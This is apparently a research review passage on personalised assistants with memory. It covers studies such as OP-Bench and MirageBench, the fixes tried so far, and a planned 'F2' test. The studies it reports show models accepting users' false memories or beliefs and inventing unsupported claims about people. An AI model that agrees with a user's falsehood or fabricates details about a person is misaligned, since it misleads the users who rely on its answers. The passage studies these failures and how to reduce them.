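GPT-5.6-sol still answered only 66 to 76% of the plain factual questions correctly with those three systems. The comparison did not test the model on the same questions without memory, so these scores don't show whether memory reduced its accuracy.

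An accurate memory about a user can still lead an assistant to a wrong answer. Knowing that a user is a cardiologist should affect how technical the assistant's explanation is, but not which treatment it says the evidence favours. Ning and colleagues selected questions from three benchmarks where the retrieved memories were accurate and relevant. Adding the memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The sample may be small, though, because all the published percentages are consistent with only 25 questions per benchmark.

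In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in three small open models, which answered fewer factual questions correctly as the prompt included more of the user's history. They also had even smaller models play students who learn facts by talking to a teacher model. The students scored 10.5% lower on average when the teacher had the user's history. It is unknown whether human students would be affected in the same way.

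None of these experiments uses answers written in the user's voice. The false answer attracts the model because the user believed it or had talked about it. The results still matter for writing F2. If Dana used to insist that meetings were on Fridays, a false reply with "Friday" matches both her style and her old opinion, so a model that picks it may be agreeing with her rather than imitating her style. To measure imitation, a test writer should choose a false fact that the person never endorsed.

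#### False memories

A user can also be wrong about what they have told the assistant. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026; a different team from EverMemBench's) altered details from the long conversations in LoCoMo and wrote 200 questions that treat the altered version as true. For example, if a user had mentioned a holiday in Lisbon, a question might refer to their holiday in Madrid. Another 100 questions contain an error about the world.

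A judge model scored each reply from 0 (fully accepts the falsehood) to 100 (fully resists it). The table compares models without memory to the same models with four memory methods.

| Model | False memory: no memory | False memory: with memory | Factual error: no memory | Factual error: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 22.2–26.8 | 81.0 | 37.8–44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0–17.1 | 88.6 | 55.8–62.0 |
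| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 16.7–26.8 | 92.4 | 52.1–59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 18.5–25.8 | 91.6 | 40.8–56.9 |

Three of the four models were easy to mislead about the past even without memory, when they could have said they had no record to check. Memory made them worse, although a record of the real conversation should help expose the error. One possible reason is that the system retrieves a close match, such as a note about a holiday, that seems to confirm the question, and the model overlooks that the city is wrong.

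If so, these questions are more directly relevant to F2 than the other tests of agreement. The altered memories resemble the half-true details in some F2 options. They show how a model that has the right record can still accept a false fact, but not that a familiar voice makes this more likely.

OP-Bench's overall result is less relevant. Hu, Long and colleagues report that memory lowered the average score by 26 to 61%, but over three quarters of the questions test for irrelevant personal remarks or repetitive answers, and an answer can have either fault without being false.

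### Invented facts about the user

A draft can also go wrong when there is no false belief to agree with, because the model guesses at what it doesn't know about the person. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured this with MirageBench, a test with 150 fictional people who each have 15 attributes. A model sees only three facts about a person, such as a job, a hobby and something about a pet, and then performs six tasks, from choosing a birthday gift to describing the person's home.

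A judge model sorted 143,616 claims by 12 models into four classes:

- *grounded* claims repeat what the user said;
- *reasonable* claims follow from it by one step of common sense;
- *stereotype* claims rely on the person's occupation or social group;
- *fabricated* claims have no basis in the three facts.

The last two classes count as unsupported. They made up 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest share, and 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, the highest. A human annotator checked 400 of the judge's decisions and agreed with the judge on whether the claim was supported in 95% of them.

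An unsupported claim can still be true, so the average unsupported rate of 41.6% is not an error rate. If a model guesses that a software engineer has a modern flat, the claim counts as unsupported even if the hidden profile confirms it. Models made more unsupported claims about people who fit a stereotype (44.8%) than about people who defied one (37.0%), although their guesses about the first group were presumably right more often.

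The share of claims that were unsupported also depended heavily on the task. It was 27% for claims about gifts, which can draw on a stated hobby, and 58% for claims about the home. It was 48% for letters of recommendation, because they call for achievements and the three facts contained none. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer about the person, with evidence, the judge rejected only 0.7 to 4.6% of the claims. The models were evidently able to stay close to the evidence, but the writing tasks encouraged detail.

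This differs from an F2 error, where the test's author supplies the falsehood and the model fails to reject it. MirageBench has no answer options, and its judge doesn't score style. MirageBench better shows what could go wrong when an assistant writes freely on Dana's behalf, since "I'll be late, school run" could pass for something she would write.

Invented facts could also cause F2 errors later if a memory system stores them. In a small pilot with two of the fictional people, models updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, which isn't surprising because the instructions told models to retain earlier attributes. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. A model that later relied on such a profile could choose a false reply because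 the profile supported it, regardless of the reply's style.

### Simulated people who know too much

Accuracy can also make a persona less realistic. Companies and researchers sometimes use language models to simulate survey respondents, and a simulated person shouldn't know things that the real person wouldn't. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, use the term *knowledge leakage* for cases where the simulated person does.

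Asking the simulated person what they know isn't enough to detect it. In one check, the researchers told a model that the person had never heard of an item, such as psyllium husk, and then asked whether the person knew it. Two models each answered 96 such questions and never claimed to know a real item.

The ratings gave a different result. The researchers paired every real item with an invented, similar-looking name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, and the same simulated person rated both from 1 to 7. If the model did not use its knowledge of the real items, the two ratings should be about equal. But across five models, real items with a good reputation scored 0.32 points higher than their invented twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and all five models showed the effect.

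Items with a bad reputation seemed to show no effect on average (+0.08) because two opposite effects cancelled out. Simulated people rated household chemicals with a documented hazard 0.57 points below their twins, but rated brands with a poor record 0.63 points above theirs.

Lee, Lee and colleagues explain this by splitting the effect into two parts, familiarity and facts. Let *p* be the difference for items with a good reputation and *n* the difference for those with a bad one. If familiarity raises both equally, and the facts raise *p* and lower *n* by the same amount, then (*p* + *n*)/2 measures the effect of familiarity and (*p* − *n*)/2 measures the effect of the facts.

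| Items | *p* | *n* | Familiarity | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.29 | −0.57 | −0.14 | +0.43 |
| Brands | +0.51 | +0.63 | +0.57 | −0.06 |

The ratings for chemicals mainly reflected what the model knew about the product, while those for brands mainly reflected that the name was real. The survey question about chemicals was also more directly about the documented hazard than the one about brands.

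The study has no human comparison. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still trust it more than "Psyllyer humb", because only psyllium husk sounds real. Some of the 0.32 points may therefore reflect how an uninformed person would respond.

Leakage resembles F1 more than F2, because the answer includes true information that doesn't belong in it. Leakage would matter for an assistant that has access to more conversations than the user does. If Dana's boss has announced in a chat Dana can't see that the Thursday meeting will be cancelled, a reply in Dana's name shouldn't mention it. The fact-versus-style matrix can't detect this mistake, because it treats every true fact as one the person could have stated.

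### What the fixes cost

Simple warnings improve accuracy at the expense of personalisation, as we would expect if the two were inherently at odds. Xiang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek to use memory only where appropriate. With the full dialogue, this improved its results by 31.6% when memory conflicted with evidence, but lowered them by 13 to 21% on questions where the model should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, with average losses of 10 to 28%.

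Hu, Long and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answers. The more effective ones raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but lowered recall on LoCoMo by up to 8.5%. The gentler ones left recall intact but raised OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7%.

An instruction to be objective worked better against irrelevant self-descriptions. Akpinar and colleagues found that it reduced the change these descriptions caused in Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on hard factual questions from 22% to 0.3%. The older Sonnet 3 remained unreliable, with the change falling from 89% to 58%. All the accuracy figures given earlier from that study were measured with the instruction included.

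Other fixes separate answering the question from adapting the answer to the user. Okite and colleagues had one model answer without seeing the preference and another edit the answer to suit it. For Llama 3 70B, the breakage rate fell from 5.6% to 1.1%. Overall failures, which include correct answers that don't follow the preference, fell less, from 9.0% to 6.5%. By subtraction, correct answers that didn't follow the preference rose from 3.4% to 5.4%, so this fix also had a small drawback.

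Sun, Zhan and colleagues instead changed the model's internal activity. A detector estimates whether the user's history is distorting the answer, and the method removes the history's influence only when the risk is high. For Llama 3.1 8B with a user profile, accuracy on factual questions rose from 17.2% to 75.2%, and accuracy on personal questions hardly changed (47.2% to 46.4%). Removing the influence without the finer adjustment gave 80.8% on factual questions and 37.6% on personal ones. The method needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

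Ning and colleagues' MemAdapter works with any model. It has the model identify when each memory would be misleading, determine its role in the current request, and check the answer against those decisions. The following results use a basic search over past chats.

| Model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Factual | 59.3% | 79.0% |
| | Using the user's preferences | 49.0% | 81.0% |
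| GPT-5.6-sol | Factual | 74.0% | 80.3% |
| | Using the user's preferences | 75.7% | 70.7% |

DeepSeek improved on both kinds of question, and its factual accuracy rose above the 74.3% it scored without memory. Three rounds of ordinary reflection raised factual accuracy only to 63.3%, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. GPT-5.6-sol, which had less room to improve, lost some personalisation. The conflict between accuracy and personalisation therefore isn't inevitable, but a method that removes it in one model may reintroduce some of it in another.

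Researchers have paid less attention to claims that models invent. Sun, Zhang and Sheng tested whether a model can flag its own unsupported claims, which would let a memory system filter them out. For 9 of the 12 models, the self-check was fairly good at identifying which of the model's responses contained the most unsupported claims, but it was a poor way to compare models. For example, Qwen3-8B rated 13% of its claims as unsupported while the judge rated 49% that way, and Kimi-K2.5 rated 58% as unsupported while the judge rated 43%.

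For replies in a user's own voice, Okite and colleagues' two steps suggest a method that none of these studies tried. The assistant would first draft a plain reply from the chat history, which would be F1, and then rewrite it in the user's style to get the key. Comparing the two versions would show whether the rewrite had changed a fact. This would protect against imitation errors and inventions added during the rewrite, but if the first draft had the wrong day, the version in Dana's voice would repeat it.
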